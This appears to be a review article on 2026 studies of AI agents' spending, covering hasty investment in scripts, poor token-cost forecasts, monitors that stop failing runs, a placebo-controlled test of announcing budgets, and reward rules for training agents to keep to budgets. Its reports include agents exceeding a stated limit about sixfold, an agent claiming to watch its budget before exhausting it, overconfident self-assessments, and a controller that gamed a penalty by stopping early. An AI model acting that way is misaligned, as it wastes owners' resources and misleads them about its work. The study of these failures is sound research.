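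| Model | Colored balls | Math problems, no code | Code required | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

Three of the models became hasty when they had to submit code, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so mainly when it had to build working scripts. The math problems alone did not have this effect. In the ball game, Opus said it was "still gathering information". In the script version, it began by writing a script for the current problem, and in one session it didn't mention its budget until it had one script left.

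GPT-5.4-mini also invested too little. It wrote no scripts in 13 of the 24 script sessions and averaged about one per session out of a possible three. The table counts only the investments a model made, so GPT-5.4-mini's 88% is based on few scripts. The other three models used most or all of their budget, but too early.

Early investment is less foolish than these scores suggest, because the models didn't know that Wang and Xu had placed a rare type near the start. If all mixtures of common and rare types were equally likely, an agent with no other information would earn an average of 37.0 points by investing at the second appearance and 36.7 by investing at the first, a difference of only 0.3 points. But the same model waited in one version and rushed in another, although the sequences and the rules for investing were nearly identical, and this inconsistency is stronger evidence of a problem.

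Wang and Xu also tested whether a higher price would make Claude Haiku more careful. They charged up to 24 points per investment, and at 24 points almost no type appears often enough to recover the price. With a budget of three investments, raising the price from 0 to 24 points lowered Haiku's chance of investing in a type at first sight from 23% to 6% in the ball game. When Haiku had to submit code, the chance stayed between 97% and 100%.

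Haiku responded to higher prices in the ball game mostly by waiting longer, but it still bought at least one investment in every session. At the highest price, when it should have stopped buying, it lost an average of 33.4 points in the ball game and 38.5 with code. The best possible result was about zero.

Training on the ball game did not solve the problem either. Wang and Xu used reinforcement learning to train an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, until the share of its investments made at first sight fell from 74% to 6%. The share was just as low when coins, arrows or potions replaced the balls. But with math problems it was no lower than before training, and with working scripts it was 95%.

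Wang and Xu suggest, but did not test, that coding practice during training may be responsible. Models usually practice on unrelated problems and earn a separate reward for each, so a script written for one problem is no use in later ones. The two GPT models might also have waited more often if they could have reasoned before writing code. But reasoning was switched off in every version, so this can't explain why they did worse with scripts than with balls.

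As a remedy, Wang and Xu propose using one agent to decide when a script is worth building and another to write it. Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol seem well suited to the first job, since in the math version without code neither ever invested at first sight. GPT-5.4-mini might be too cautious for it, because it made no investment in 17 of the 24 sessions of that version.

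## Whether agents can predict what they will spend

To decide whether to escalate, an agent needs a rough idea of what the rest of the job will cost. Two research teams with some members in common tested agents' estimates in 2026 and found that they are usually too low, both before the agents start and while they work. Agents often don't recognize that a run will fail until most of the budget is gone.

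### What a coding agent consumes

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified four times each. On average, a problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a coding question that a model answers in one go.

Nearly all of these were input tokens. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, history reread from the cache was the largest part of the bill at every stage of the work, even though a cached token costs far less than a written one. The bill is hard to predict because the amount of rereading grows faster than the number of turns, so an agent that underestimates its turns will underestimate the bill by even more.

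The problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. Token use also varied between runs of the same model on the same problem. The largest run used about twice as many tokens as the smallest on average, and up to 30 times as many in extreme cases. Human judgments of difficulty predicted token use only roughly. Of the problems that developers expected to fix in under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

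Runs that cost more were not reliably more accurate. When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then leveled off. In the more expensive runs, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. The extra spending may be more a result of failure than a cause of it, since an agent that goes wrong early will also take longer.

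Agents also kept using tokens on problems they couldn't solve. All eight models solved 230 of the problems, and none solved another 100. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the unsolved problems than on the solved ones, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million more.

### Estimates made before the work begins

Bai and colleagues then asked the agents to predict their token use. The agents could look through the code and run existing tests, but had to return an estimate instead of a fix. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, so the predictions accounted for at most about 15% of the variation. Every model tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens, where the estimates stayed modest even when actual use reached the millions.

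The instructions included a worked example with an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have anchored the models' answers. But when Bai and colleagues removed the example, the two models that still followed the instructions underestimated by even more.

Some models also spend a lot on the estimate itself. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task. Sonnet 4.5 spent about a third as much on the estimate as on the task, and GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much.

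Some of the error is unavoidable, because nobody can know in advance whether a run will be expensive. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a small forecasting program on recorded runs and compared it with four other methods, including the agents' own estimates. The program's average error was 2% higher than that of the best alternative in each comparison when it made forecasts before a run started, but 28% lower when it made them during the run.

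The agents' own estimates also became more reliable during the run. Ouyang and colleagues asked agents for ranges that should contain the true cost 90% of the time. The ranges they gave at the start contained it 52.7% of the time, and those they gave between steps contained it 77.0%.

### Asking again at every turn

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such repeated estimates. An agent first does a task without a budget, while a program records how many tokens each turn uses and whether the agent succeeds. The program then shows the same model the record up to the end of the first turn, along with the tokens used so far and a token limit for the whole task. The model must either give a range for the number of tokens still needed or answer "impossible". The program repeats this for every later turn except the last, without ever showing the model what happened next.

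For a run that succeeded, let *R* be the true remaining cost. A range from *low* to *high* scores

1 − (*high* − *low*) / *R*

if it contains *R*, and zero if it doesn't. The score can't fall below zero, and "impossible" also scores zero. Suppose the true remaining cost is 1,000 tokens. A range of 800 to 1,200 contains it and is 400 wide, so it scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A range of 950 to 1,050 scores 0.9. A range of 500 to 1,500 scores nothing, because it is as wide as the cost itself, and a range of 700 to 950 scores nothing because it misses.

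The instructions were to give the narrowest range that would still contain the true cost, with no required confidence level. A model's ranges may therefore miss often because it kept them narrow as instructed, so a low hit rate alone doesn't prove overconfidence.

Three of the four environments have token budgets. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a grid, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Search-R1 contains questions that take several searches to answer, and SWE-bench contains software problems.

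In the fourth, Warehouse, the agent runs a firm that orders electronics from manufacturers and supplies five retailers. The demand figures come from 22 weeks of sales at a real US distributor. The firm starts with $500,000 and no stock, and its warehouse can hold 50,000 units. The firm pays manufacturers 30% in advance, but the retailers pay 30 days after a sale. Goods take about a month to arrive by sea or six days by air.

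Warehouse has three budgets: dollars spent, weeks elapsed, and storage, which Lin and colleagues measure in item-weeks. A thousand units stored for four weeks use 4,000 item-weeks. The budgets interact, since a large order can increase sales but also ties up cash and takes up storage. The model has to predict whether the firm will reach a cash target within all three limits and, if so, give a range for each.

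The table shows how often each model completed the task, followed by how often its ranges contained the true remaining cost. Warehouse has only the second figure because no set amount of money earned by the firm counts as success.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72%; 30% | 76%; 23% | 56%; 46% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69%; 22% | 71%; 37% | 52%; 45% | 17% |
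| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69%; 23% | 54%; 21% | 39%; 9% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58%; 44% | 68%; 21% | 35%; 36% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33%; 7% | 35%; 0% | 7%; 11% | 17% |

Models that were good at the tasks were not reliably good at predicting what the tasks would cost. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, but they apply this figure to the predicted ranges in one place and to the feasibility verdicts in another. The rates in the table give a correlation of about 0.4 between success and accurate ranges. Almost all of it comes from Qwen, which did badly at both, and the correlation among the other four models is close to zero.

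### Optimism and late alarms

When an agent's predicted range missed its actual spending, the range was usually too low. This was true for all twenty combinations of model and environment, and at every stage of the run. Weaker models gave more optimistic estimates than stronger ones, even though they were more likely to run into trouble.

The models were also slow to recognize failure. In failed runs, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. On Search-R1, where runs are short, three of the five models never identified a failing run.

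Even the late warnings may not require much insight into the task. A model that has used 2,300 of 2,500 tokens can predict from the count alone that it will run out, without assessing whether its approach to the puzzle was sound.

An experiment that set no budget supports this suspicion. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) showed models partial records of coding runs and asked how likely the agent was to succeed. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. But it fell slightly more on runs that went on to succeed than on runs that failed, so the drop did not help identify failing runs. Estimates were high again when models reviewed finished work. Gemini 3 Pro gave its solutions a 77% chance of being correct on average, but only 22% were.

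### Ending a run that looks hopeless

An owner could have a program end a run the first time the model answers "impossible". Lin and colleagues calculated from their records that, depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Most of these savings come from Warehouse, which is why they are so large even though the alarms come late. The table shows savings as a range across the five models, and its other columns are totals for all five.

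| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | False "impossible" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 41 of 251 | 2 |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 172 of 398 | 15 |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 44 of 125 | 0 |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 293 of 320 | 545 |

Nearly all the false alarms come from Warehouse too. GPT-5.2 wrongly answered "impossible" 176 times over 64 runs that met their targets. It could answer at most 11 times per run, so these errors were spread over at least 16 runs, a quarter of the total, and the program would have ended each of those runs.

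The failures in Warehouse are also partly artificial, because Lin and colleagues chose the cash targets and limits after the runs had finished, so that half of the runs would meet them. The SWE-bench results are more relevant to everyday use. The rule would have stopped about a third of the failed runs there, with no false alarms, although the researchers checked only a sample of turns from these long runs.

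The calculation also leaves out the cost of asking. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, show that ending runs early lowers the cost per solved task only if

share of running cost avoided > monitoring cost as a share of running cost + share of successful runs lost

In one test, running GPT-5.6 Luna on 425 software problems cost $28.44. Having a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check the runs every few steps would have cost $33.20, more than the runs themselves. When Luna judged its own runs, the cost per solved problem rose by 8.4%. These judges were given only the last three steps of each run. A judge given the full record might be more accurate, but it would have to process more text.

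Liang and colleagues instead trained small models to recognize failing runs, which reduced the cost of monitoring to 44 cents. The monitor lowered the cost per solved problem by 4.5% and kept 99% of the successful runs, but stopped only 5% of the failing ones. On a harder set of problems, the cost per solved problem fell by 24%, but the monitor also ended 28% of the runs that would have succeeded, so the saving may not be worthwhile for someone who needs those problems solved.

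They also object to using a budget to decide whether a run is worth continuing. A run that would go over budget and then succeed counts as a failure in BAGEN, but the owner might gladly pay the difference. Their monitor instead predicts whether the agent will solve the problem at all.

After stopping a run, the owner can give up on the task or try again. Trying again makes sense only if the attempt was bad, not if the task is too hard for the agent. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, used 147,002 recorded coding runs to test whether early-warning monitors can distinguish the two cases. When successful and failed attempts at the same task were compared after 20,000 tokens, the monitors picked the successful one about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

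When the original run and its replacement shared a limit of 75,000 tokens, letting the original continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens than any restart rule. But the monitors were fairly simple, and the largest was a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

Each new attempt in that comparison also had to start from scratch. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a system that passes the edits from an abandoned attempt to the next one. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, this raised the share of problems one model solved from 66.6% to 71.8%, compared with 66.8% when restarting from scratch.

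### Training a model to estimate better

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make the predictions. They first gave it examples with correct answers, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded narrow ranges containing the true cost. Neither stage trained the model to keep to a budget.

On simple Sokoban puzzles with one box, the examples alone raised the model's accuracy in judging whether a run was possible from 25.5% to about 90%. Half of the test cases were possible, so the untrained model did worse than random guessing. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and mainly needed to learn the form of the answer.

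Accurate ranges were harder to learn. The share of ranges that contained the true cost rose from 10.5% to 47% after both stages of training. A model can easily exceed 47% by giving wider ranges. One version trained on examples with very wide ranges reached 97%, but its ranges were too wide to be useful.

The 47% applies only to Sokoban. The same model reached 57% on Search-R1 and 79% for dollar costs in Warehouse. Training largely failed on SWE-bench, where the model gave its answer in the right format only about half the time and none of its ranges contained the true cost. Models trained in one environment and tested in another kept only 17% to 36% of their reward, so an owner would probably need past runs of similar tasks to train a useful forecaster.

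Reinforcement learning without the examples didn't work. The model either learned to answer "impossible" every time, which earned a small reward whenever that answer was right, or gave a single number instead of a range.

### Predicting from a record and predicting while spending

All of these estimates are for runs that had already finished. Lin and colleagues chose this method because estimating uses tokens, so an agent that made estimates as it worked would change the total it was trying to predict. They leave live estimation to future work.

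Recorded runs are a fair test of a separate program that watches an agent and may stop it, because the program doesn't influence the agent before that point. Ouyang and colleagues used recorded runs to show that their forecaster could save 21.3% of tokens compared with a fixed budget, while letting just as many runs finish. They did not measure whether those runs solved their tasks.

The method gives weaker evidence about an agent that manages its own spending. In BAGEN, the agent did the task without a budget, but the later questions stated one. A model asked whether it can finish within 2,500 tokens might reasonably estimate how many it would need if it tried to use few, which the original agent had no reason to do. This could explain some of the optimism, but probably not all of it, since the agents Bai and colleagues tested also guessed too low when nobody mentioned a budget.

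In a live run, an estimate can also affect what the agent does next. An agent that expects to need 300 more tokens may skip its final checks and so make the estimate come true. If it concludes that its approach is hopeless, it may switch to one that works. A recorded run can't show either effect, because its ending is fixed.

The recorded ending is also only one of several possible endings. A second run from the same point might have spent much more or less, or succeeded where the first failed. A forecast that success is possible could therefore be correct and still be marked wrong because that particular run failed. Running the agent several times from the same point would distinguish poor forecasts from sound ones that missed by chance.

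Finally, a program asked the models in BAGEN a question at every turn, and they only had to answer it. A working agent would have to think of the question itself and then act on the answer. Some agents judged their search results useless but kept searching, which suggests that an agent can reach a judgment and still fail to act on it.

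## A randomized test of announcing a budget to coding agents

In 2026, Nabi and colleagues tested whether agents that repaired short programs would act on a budget. In 5,835 runs, they varied separately whether software enforced a token limit and whether the agent was told about it while working. Enforcing the limit greatly reduced both token use and success. Announcing it helped no more than adding an unrelated sentence to the prompt, and agents told of an unenforced limit used about six times that many tokens on average.

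### Repairing programs on a token budget

The main test used 136 tasks from HumanEvalFix, a collection of short Python programs with human-written bugs. At each turn, the model returned a complete revised program. Software ran it on hidden tests and sent back only the number it passed. The model kept trying until a version passed every test or the run reached a limit. The main model was Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model that Nabi and colleagues ran in compressed form on ordinary processors.

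For each call, the software counts all the tokens the model reads, including the repeated history, and all the tokens it writes. If the first prompt has 250 tokens, each program 150 and each test report 30, the first attempt uses 400 tokens, the second 580 and the third 760.

The medium cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Before each call, the software adds up the tokens already used, the text the model is about to read and a reserve of 512 tokens for its answer. If the sum exceeds the cap, the run ends. In the example, the sum is 1,342 before the second attempt and 2,102 before the third, so the run ends after two attempts with 980 tokens used and 552 unused.

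Nabi and colleagues expected that announcing a budget to coding agents would help. Psychologists have found that people do better with a specific, difficult target than with a general instruction, as long as they can track their progress. An agent that knows its budget is small might likewise waste less of it.

### A placebo for prompts

The announcement was one sentence in the agent's instructions, with the total budget and the rule that all input and output tokens counted toward it. If agents given this sentence did better than agents without it, they might have used the information, or an extra sentence might have changed the model's output regardless of its meaning. Drug trials have the same problem, so researchers give the comparison group a placebo.

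The placebo was a sentence of matched length that described the task as "one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations". Agents that read it worked under the same cap but didn't know about it, so any difference between them and the agents that read the announcement should come from the content of the two sentences.

Other researchers have found that irrelevant text can change a model's results. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes adding French–English vocabulary to the prompt to help a small French language model with English test questions. The relevant vocabulary raised scores by 2.33 percentage points, but unrelated entries raised them by 2.60. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts unrelated to the questions that still improved the answers. With the prompts they found, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73% on seven sets of questions, compared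 with 60% with a standard instruction to reason step by step. They selected the best of many candidates, so an arbitrary sentence would probably have a much smaller effect.

### What the cap did and what the announcement did

Each condition in the table has 544 runs, four for each of the 136 tasks. The last column shows the total tokens used in a condition divided by the number of successful runs.

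| Sentence in the prompt | Cap enforced? | Solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| Budget | no | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| None | yes | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Placebo | yes | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Budget | yes | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

Among agents that were given no extra sentence, the cap lowered the success rate by 20.0 percentage points (95% interval, 15.4 to 25.0). It also reduced the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179.

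The twelvefold saving is an average, and an owner deciding whether to lift the cap needs to know how many tokens each additional success takes. The uncapped agents succeeded in 109 more runs than the silently capped ones and used about 5.1 million more tokens, or roughly 47,000 per additional success. That is about 40 times the average per success under the cap. Whether lifting the cap is worthwhile depends on how much the owner values a repaired program.

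A larger cap might have kept many of those successes at a lower price. Nabi and colleagues also tested 18 programs from QuixBugs, another collection of small bugs. Agents succeeded in 63.0% of runs when the budget was enough for one attempt, 70.8% when it was enough for two, and 82.4% when it was enough for four.

Announcing the cap did not help. Agents that read the announcement did 2.8 points worse than those that read the placebo, with a 95% interval from −6.2 to +0.7. The true effect could be zero or a small loss, but a gain of more than a point is unlikely. Nabi and colleagues had decided in advance that effects of 10 points or more would interest them, and every effect in the interval is well below that size.

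The announcement beat the silent cap by 4.4 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 8.1, but the placebo beat the silent cap by 7.2 points. Without the placebo, they would have reached a different conclusion, because the announcement's gain alone looks like evidence that agents benefit from knowing their budget.

Another promising result had come from the QuixBugs tasks, where agents that knew the budget did 7.4 points better under the tightest cap, though on only 18 tasks. Nabi and colleagues followed this up on the 136 main tasks with a cap of 1,000 tokens, enough for about one attempt. This time, agents told the budget did 4.2 points worse than those given the placebo, with an interval from −8.1 to −0.2.

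This follow-up also casts some doubt on the size of the placebo's benefit. Under the tight cap, the placebo raised the solve rate by only 4.1 points over silence. The silently capped agents also solved a smaller share of runs with 1,532 tokens (53.5%) than with 1,000 (57.4%). That drop must be due to chance, because an agent that doesn't know its cap behaves the same way until the software stops it, and a larger cap can only help. If the silent agents were unlucky under the medium cap, the benefit of adding a sentence is smaller than 7.2 points. The comparison between the announcement and the placebo is unaffected, because it doesn't use the silent agents.

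### Countdowns and other wordings

An agent told its budget only once may lose track of it, so Nabi and colleagues also tested a countdown that showed the agent its remaining tokens at each turn. Agents with the countdown solved the task in 58.0% of runs, compared with 58.7% for agents that instead saw a neutral line about a log entry at each turn.

Three other versions changed the announcement. Agents told to plan their work and stay within budget solved the task in 56.5% of runs. Agents warned that exceeding the budget would end the attempt immediately solved it in 54.3%. Agents given a more realistic figure, the budget minus the 512-token reserve, solved it in 58.7%.

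Each of these versions had only 138 runs, too few to detect a difference of a few points. The countdown also had little chance to be useful, because an agent whose budget covers two attempts sees the number change about once before the run ends. A research agent with 100 searches can adjust its plans many times.

An agent that knows its budget can do little differently in this task. It must return a whole program at every turn, so it can't save money by looking at fewer files or choosing a cheaper tool. It could write more briefly, but the software sets aside 512 tokens for the next answer however short it is. It also has no need to save tokens for a final submission, since every attempt counts as one.

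Longer coding jobs are different in this respect. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents could run up to 120 commands in a software project and had to submit their work explicitly. The researchers say they added a running count of commands because, without it, agents tended to use up the budget exploring and submit nothing. They don't report success rates with and without the count, but it would plausibly help, because an agent that knows it has five commands left can stop exploring and submit.

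### A stated limit with nothing to enforce it

The second row of the main table is the most direct test of restraint. Agents told that their budget was 1,532 tokens used 9,281 on average, about 6.1 times the budget. That was only 8% less than the 10,088 tokens used by agents that were not told of a limit.

A hidden safety ceiling ended any run that was about to pass 40,000 tokens. It stopped 121 of the runs with a stated limit and 136 of those without. These made up nearly all of the failures, which numbered about 128 with a stated limit and 144 without. Both averages would have been higher without the ceiling.

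Most of the overspending came from a minority of runs. The table doesn't give the share of unenforced runs that stayed within 1,532 tokens, but the last row allows an estimate. The agents in that row read the same sentence, had no reason to behave differently until the software stopped them, and solved 57.9% of their runs within the cap. About the same share of the unenforced runs probably finished within budget. Those runs ended early because an early attempt happened to pass, which takes no restraint. To produce the overall average, the other runs must have averaged roughly 21,000 tokens, nearly 14 times the limit.

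The 8% saving is also poor evidence that the agents tried to economize. Agents with a stated limit solved slightly more tasks, and 15 fewer of their runs reached the ceiling. If each of those 15 runs ended about 29,000 tokens earlier as a result, that would account for the entire saving. The agents may therefore have used fewer tokens only because they succeeded more often. The higher success rate could be another effect of adding a sentence. Nabi and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation, but they couldn't test it because they had no group that read the placebo without a cap.

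The overspending should not be attributed entirely to the agents' choices. After each failed attempt, the software reported the test result and waited for another program. Nabi and colleagues describe no command for stopping. Apart from solving the task, an agent could end a run only by sending three replies without code, and it would have had to work out that rule for itself. Most commercial coding agents can declare their work finished, which makes it easier for them to stay within a limit.

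### Small models, short tasks and a changed plan

Nabi and colleagues originally planned to test a leading commercial model on bugs in full software projects. They had no budget for the cloud service, so they made the short repair tasks their main test and left the larger experiment for others to run. They also changed the rule for setting caps, because the first version set caps too low for even one attempt on seven of eleven QuixBugs practice tasks. Finally, they reduced the feedback from the tests after the agent solved 26 of 27 pilot runs, mostly on the first try.

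Nabi and colleagues dated each change to their plan and report making it before looking at the results it affected. However, they kept the plan in their own archive rather than with an outside registry, so readers have to trust the dates. A bigger problem is how widely the findings apply, because the researchers adjusted the tasks and caps until the budget mattered. This made the experiment more sensitive, but it also made the budgets unusually small. Anthropic's token countdown has a minimum budget of 20,000 tokens, 13 times the medium cap, and Anthropic advises developers to start with an amount that would cover 99% of their past tasks.

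The experiment also depends almost entirely on one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. The second model, Qwen3-4B, solved 11.1% of runs without a cap and none with one, so its results can't show whether an announcement helps. Qwen3-Coder-30B's training data may have included some of the tasks. When Nabi and colleagues renamed the programs' entry points, the model's success rate without a cap fell from 77.2% to 59.8% on the tasks they retested. Under the cap, the announcement did 3.2 points better than the placebo on the renamed tasks and 7.1 points worse on the originals, but these groups were small.

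Using only one placebo also weakens the test. The placebo sentence mentions an evaluation, and models may work differently when a prompt suggests they are being tested. If so, the placebo wasn't neutral, and the announcement might compare more favorably with a sentence about something else. Nabi and colleagues propose repeating the test with several placebos that vary in length, tone and topic.

Stronger models don't necessarily manage a token budget well either. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, jobs with millions of items, such as judging whether products match shoppers' searches. Each agent had 5 million tokens, far too few to read every item with a large model, so it had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a small trained model or a program. The agents knew the run would end at the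 limit, and they could check how many tokens they had left at any time.

Even so, 21 of the 60 runs reached the token limit, and 8 of those had not delivered the required output. Four of the eight were GPT-5.6 Sol runs. In one run, the summary of its reasoning included "keeping an eye on the budget to ensure I don't exceed it". It then started a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another, and the budget ran out soon afterward. It could check its remaining budget, but evidently did not estimate how many tokens the script would use before running it.

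Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs with the same stated budget but no cutoff. Some results improved greatly. Opus 5's average score at detecting AI-written text rose from 0.71 to 0.93, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Part of these improvements may be luck, because they repeated only runs that had gone badly. They reported how well the new runs did but not what they spent, so readers can't tell from this test whether these models would keep to a limit by themselves. They also had no comparison group of agents that didn't know about the budget.

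### Why stated prices had more effect

The result seems to conflict with the experiment on priced API calls, in which agents that saw prices and a running total cut their spending by more than half. Part of the conflict arises because the main results measure different things. Nabi and colleagues mainly compared success under an enforced cap, where no agent can spend much more than another. The API experiment measured spending without enforcement, so it is better compared with the 8% reduction among uncapped coding agents, which is still much smaller.

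The API experiment had no placebo, but that can explain only part of its result. An extra sentence might lead an agent to make fewer calls, but without price information the agent wouldn't know which tools are cheap. The agents in that experiment switched to cheaper tools, so they must have used at least some of the price information.

A more likely explanation is that the API agents' spending was easier to track. They made few purchases, and a program kept the running total for them. The uncapped coding agents were told the limit once and then had to count their own tokens, including history that the software charged for again at every turn. *TASE* (2025), a test of how well models count tokens and write to a set length, found that most models lose accuracy quickly as the text gets longer. Bai and colleagues found that agents have more trouble predicting input tokens than output tokens,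 and here input made up a growing share of the charge.

A model can shorten its writing without counting tokens exactly. In an example from *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024), a model given a budget of 50 tokens for a reasoning problem wrote 86, which was still several times shorter than its answer without a budget. A model can shorten its answer to a reasoning problem by leaving out steps, but a repaired program has to be complete.

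The API agents could also save money in more ways, by choosing a cheaper tool, skipping a call or answering with what they had. The two experiments also used different models, and a commercial model might follow a budget instruction more closely than a compressed open one. Because all of these differed at once, the two results can't show which difference mattered most.

The budget tracker's result on software problems is harder to reconcile. Liu and colleagues tested the tracker mainly on search agents, but on software problems with an enforced cap of 50 tool calls each, it raised the success rate by 18.6 points. They did not compare this gain with a placebo, but it is much larger than the 7.2 points that a neutral sentence added in Nabi and colleagues' experiment. The tracker may have helped because tool calls are easy to count and the agent had dozens of turns in which to change course.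 Nabi and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with a limit on turns instead of tokens, which would test whether agents can use a budget that they can count.

However, a running total may not be enough for a small model. Lamb and colleagues showed Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters their total and remaining budget at every turn, but before training, the models still struggled to complete tasks within budget.

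## Training agents to keep to a budget without a cutoff

Training can make an agent much more likely to keep to a budget that nothing enforces. Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, showed this in October 2026 by penalizing small models for going over budget during training and then letting them work without a cutoff. The trained agents stayed within budget more often and solved more tasks within it, including with budgets and tasks they hadn't been trained on. They still went over on some runs, so an owner with a strict limit would need software to enforce it.

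### Practice with changing budgets

Lamb and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to a high reward and less likely if they lead to a low one. They had the model attempt each task eight times with the same budget and compared each attempt's reward with the average of the eight.

The experiments used Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. In the main environment, AppWorld, the agent carries out everyday requests in simulated versions of apps such as Spotify and Venmo. At each turn, it writes a block of Python code, which can contain several API calls, and reads the output. In the second environment, BabyAI, the agent moves through a grid of doors and objects and receives a text description of only the small area in front of it.

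The AppWorld budgets limited turns, API calls or the tokens the agent wrote, while the BabyAI budgets limited only turns. Each combination of environment, resource and model size had its own trained agent, so no agent had to balance two budgets at once. The budget varied between tasks. For the larger model on AppWorld, the turn budgets in training were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29.

The agent read its total budget at the start, and a message after every turn showed how much remained or how far over budget it was. Under most of the training methods, it could continue past the budget until it reached a ceiling of 40 or 50 turns. It could also end an AppWorld run at any time by declaring the task complete, an option that the coding agents in Nabi and colleagues' experiment lacked. The instructions included advice on saving the budgeted resource. With a turn budget, for example, the agent was told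 that a block of code uses one turn however many API calls it contains.

Lamb and colleagues report two measures. Success within budget is the share of runs that solve the task without exceeding the budget. Unenforced compliance, which they call natural compliance, is the share of runs that stay within budget without a cutoff, whether or not they solve the task. An agent that solves easy tasks quickly but never gives up on hard ones could do fairly well on the first measure and badly on the second.

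### Five ways to score a late success

Suppose the budget is 10 turns and the agent solves the task after 12. Lamb and colleagues compared ten reward rules that depend on the budget, and the table shows how five of them would score this run. All five give a reward of 1 for solving the task within 10 turns.

| Rule | Success after 12 turns | Failure within 10 turns | Failure after 12 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
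| Cutoff | run ends at 10 turns, 0 | 0 | run ends at 10 turns, 0 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 0.80 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Dual | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0 | −0.60 to −0.10 |

With the cutoff, the agent cannot take an eleventh turn, so every training run stays within the limit regardless of what the agent has learned. Gate lets the run continue but gives no credit for a late success. It also scores every failure as zero, so an agent that has already failed loses nothing by continuing past the limit. Gate-Neg subtracts a point for any overspending.

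Sigmoid-Gate subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the overrun. If *x* is the overspending as a share of the budget, the penalty is

2 / (1 + *e*^(−2*x*)) − 1

The penalty is 0.20 for going 20% over budget and 0.76 for spending twice the budget. It never exceeds 1, so a success is always worth something, however late.

Dual combines two penalties. The first is half of *x*, up to a maximum of 0.5, which comes to 0.10 in the example. The second is a fixed price for going over at all, between 0 and 0.5, which the training program sets separately for each budget. The price rises when more than 5% of the runs with that budget go over and falls when fewer do. For the larger model, each update changes it by

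0.06 × (share of runs over budget − 0.05)

If 45% of the runs with a 10-turn budget go over it, the penalty for exceeding that budget rises by 0.024. At that rate, the penalty would reach its maximum in 21 updates.

The first penalty, which depends on the size of the overrun, is useful because training compares runs within a group of eight. If all eight go over budget, they all receive the same fixed penalty, which cancels out and gives the model nothing to learn from. The size-based penalty still differs between a run that took 12 turns and one that took 18.

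### Failing on time or succeeding late

Under Gate-Neg, a run that fails within 10 turns gets a higher reward than one that succeeds after 12. Suppose six of the eight runs in a group succeed after 12 turns and the other two fail within 10. The average reward is −0.75. The failures are 0.75 above the average and the successes 0.25 below it, so training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the failed runs. Under Sigmoid-Gate, the average is 0.60, with the successes above it and the failures below. Under Gate, all eight runs get zero reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

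Gate-Neg also changes which risks are worth taking. Consider an agent near its limit that can give up for a reward of 0, or try an approach that will either solve the task in time or take it over budget. If the chance of solving it in time is *p*, trying earns an average of

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

This is positive only if *p* is above one half, so the agent should give up on a task it has a 40% chance of finishing. Under Gate, trying earns *p* on average, so the agent should try whenever *p* is above zero. If a cutoff will stop the agent anyway, giving up early loses successes and prevents no overspending. If nothing will stop the agent and the owner can't afford an overrun, giving up may be right.

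*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same problem in training a controller that manages a model's reasoning. If only overspending was penalized, the controller could avoid the penalty by stopping before it had solved a question. The training therefore also penalized wrong answers that left much of the budget unused. That would discourage premature stopping, but it would also penalize an agent for recognizing early that a task is impossible and stopping to save budget.

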